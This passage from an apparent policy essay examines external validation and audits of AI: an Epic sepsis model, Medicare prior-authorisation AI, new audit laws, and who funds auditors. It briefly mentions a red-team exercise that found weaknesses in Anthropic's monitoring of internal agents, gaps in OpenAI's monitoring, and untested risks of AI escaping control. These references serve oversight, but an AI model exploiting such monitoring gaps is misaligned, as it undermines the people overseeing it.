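Nonalgorithmic contrasts the label with a government programme that did check results, a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide in advance whether the insurer will pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI systems approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve. A label might have told readers that the vendors earn part of their income from savings on denied requests, a reason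 for suspicion, but it took a review of real cases to show how often the outcome changed. The public learned of this only after a digital rights group sued for the records.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A large university hospital can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital that buys whatever its record supplier offers may not know what to ask for.

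### Testing again at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that even a good external validation can't give a hospital the information it needs, because a model's accuracy varies between hospitals and over time. Many models also use facts about how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order and when. Youssef and colleagues would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

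They propose recurring local validation instead. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records, then runs it on current patients without showing alerts and compares the predictions with the patients' outcomes. It fine-tunes the model on those data, switches on the alerts, and repeats the test at regular intervals. Software companies already monitor their own models in a similar way.

Wong's results support the first of these steps. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold.

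Repeated testing is harder, especially for small hospitals. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 admissions a year and 3.3% of the patients develop sepsis, the average rate in Wong's study. It would have 66 cases to test the model on. If the true AUROC is 0.85, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about six points, so a year's data could easily produce anything from 0.79 to 0.91. Each quarterly test would have a margin of about 12 points. The hospital would notice within a year if the model did as badly as version 1 did at Michigan, but it could easily miss a slow decline from 0.85 to 0.80.

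The hospital also needs someone who can extract the records and apply a definition of sepsis. Once the alerts are on, a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert counts as a correct prediction of a case it helped to create. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their study, but found that sepsis rates hadn't changed noticeably after the hospitals switched to version 2.

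Hospitals could share some of this work. In Wong's study, each health system analysed its own patients in the same way and sent only the results to the others. Small hospitals could do the same with ready-made software, but if Epic supplied that software, Epic would be designing the test of its own product.

Local tests protect the hospitals that run them, but hospitals publish few of the results. A hospital choosing between two products can't run both for a year, so published results from several other hospitals are the best guide it has. Youssef and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that external validation may not be necessary.

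### Rules for frontier developers

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general, that an evaluator's finding should apply only to the version, setting and use the evaluator examined. For example, the same model may draft emails at one company and screen job applicants at another, and only the screening may need an outside check.

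Most of the new rules instead focus on the companies that develop frontier models, and several cover only catastrophic risks.

| Rule | Is it compulsory? | Who does the checking | Who engages them | What they check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign it | Qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the developer | The developer | The model |
| Illinois SB 315 | For large frontier developers, from 2028 | An outside auditor, every year | The developer, though the auditor must be financially independent of it | Whether the developer has met the law's requirements |
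| California SB 813 | No | Organisations that the state has approved | Anyone who wants an evaluation | Whatever the evaluation covers |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors | The companies | Apparently the companies' internal controls |

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must have their models tested by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", with some exceptions (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Since August 2026, the Act has also given the European Commission power to evaluate models itself and fine their developers (The Next Web, August 2026).

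Illinois passed its law in July 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an auditor each year to check that they have complied with the law.

Under SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026, a state agency will approve organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want this approval must get it by 2028, but the law doesn't require any developer to use an approved organisation. A related law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

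According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House Accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they know what standards to apply, which hardly matters if the standards turn out to be strict. But the companies can also choose auditors before anyone knows what skills the job requires.

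None of these rules guarantees that the public will see an auditor's evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and a supervisory body, and giving the public a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. That would be better than publishing nothing, but outsiders would still have to rely on the evaluator's judgement about as much as they do with METR's redacted reports.

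### Checking compliance is different from repeating a measurement

An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, or can measure the same thing the company measured and compare the results. The Illinois law requires only the first kind of check.

An auditor who checked Epic's work in this way in 2018 might well have passed the sepsis model, because nothing published suggests that Epic departed from its own method or miscalculated the AUROC. The problem emerged only when researchers at Michigan took a new measurement.

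The same thing could happen with a frontier developer, especially one with a vaguely worded framework. An auditor can confirm that the company held the required meeting and kept the minutes, but not that the model is safe.

Compliance audits can still find problems that repeating a test would miss. An auditor who read logs and talked to staff, for example, could have discovered the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues describe a successful check of this kind. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

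### Who should pay the auditors?

Kalkar and colleagues compare today's arrangements for evaluating AI to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to another agency. Investors relied on the ratings, many of which turned out to be far too generous. An AI company that chooses its own evaluator could also drop one that is too strict, which gives evaluators who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

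As a remedy, they suggest that companies pay into a common fund, whose administrators would choose and pay the evaluator. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992, but they can't choose a more lenient regulator. Car makers and the US government fund an institute that studies air pollution, where separate committees judge the research so that the funders can't. A purely voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta to add more money.

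A fund requires a law to make companies pay, and its administrators could choose auditors badly. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote such evaluation, so their field would gain from a fund. Accounting has a less drastic solution. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, but they must also fund a board that inspects the auditors' work, and American law bars auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. Illinois could add similar rules before 2028 and still let developers choose their auditors.

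### Few evaluators and unproven methods

Very few people can do this work. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators and the staff of frontier companies often know each other socially and think about risk in similar ways. Charnock and colleagues note that the METR and Redwood Research team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. From 2028, the Illinois law will require every large frontier developer it covers to have an annual audit.

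Demand may attract more people to the field, as it did in accounting, but someone also has to check their competence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which check their analysts with test samples, ideally mixed in with ordinary work so that the analysts don't know which cases are tests. A supervisor could similarly give an evaluator an AI model with a hidden fault and see whether the evaluator finds it.

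A skilled evaluator with a poor method will still get poor results. Nuclear regulators check their computer models against experimental data, but nobody can yet do the same for a test of whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient, and should tell readers when no reliable method exists. This would make audits more useful, but a company that pays for an audit and gets an inconclusive result may hire a different auditor the next year. That is another reason not to let companies choose their auditors.

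People may trust an audit more than its methods deserve. A pass could do more harm than having no audit if it persuades a government or a customer to stop asking questions. Misplaced trust would matter more under Connecticut's pilot programme, created in May 2026, which gives companies that pass some help in defending civil lawsuits. Avoiding audits altogether wouldn't prevent false assurance, because a developer's own figures already create it, as Epic's did. Instead, every report should state which version the auditor examined and what the auditor couldn't test, and the result should expire when the company releases a new model.

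### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Even an accurate audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, looked for evidence of how companies responded to evaluations. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They judged that 179 of these findings revealed a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. They also tracked 211 findings for effects on government policy and found some effect for 40, but only one led to binding action.

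Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that were counted as having no response. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly said it was responding to that finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, and companies sometimes have good reason to keep quiet about a security flaw. Some of the risks may also have disappeared when the company replaced the model.

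Epic's revision would probably fail the same test. The company made changes its critics had wanted but didn't publicly credit the Michigan study with any of them. We know version 2 is better only because Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. For most of the 154 findings, nobody has published a comparable second test.

Requiring developers to respond to an evaluator's findings would make this easier to judge, and it would cost far less than an audit. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of the evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress. Kalkar and colleagues would also have the evaluator retest after the company reports a fix, and keep the finding on record until the fix passes.
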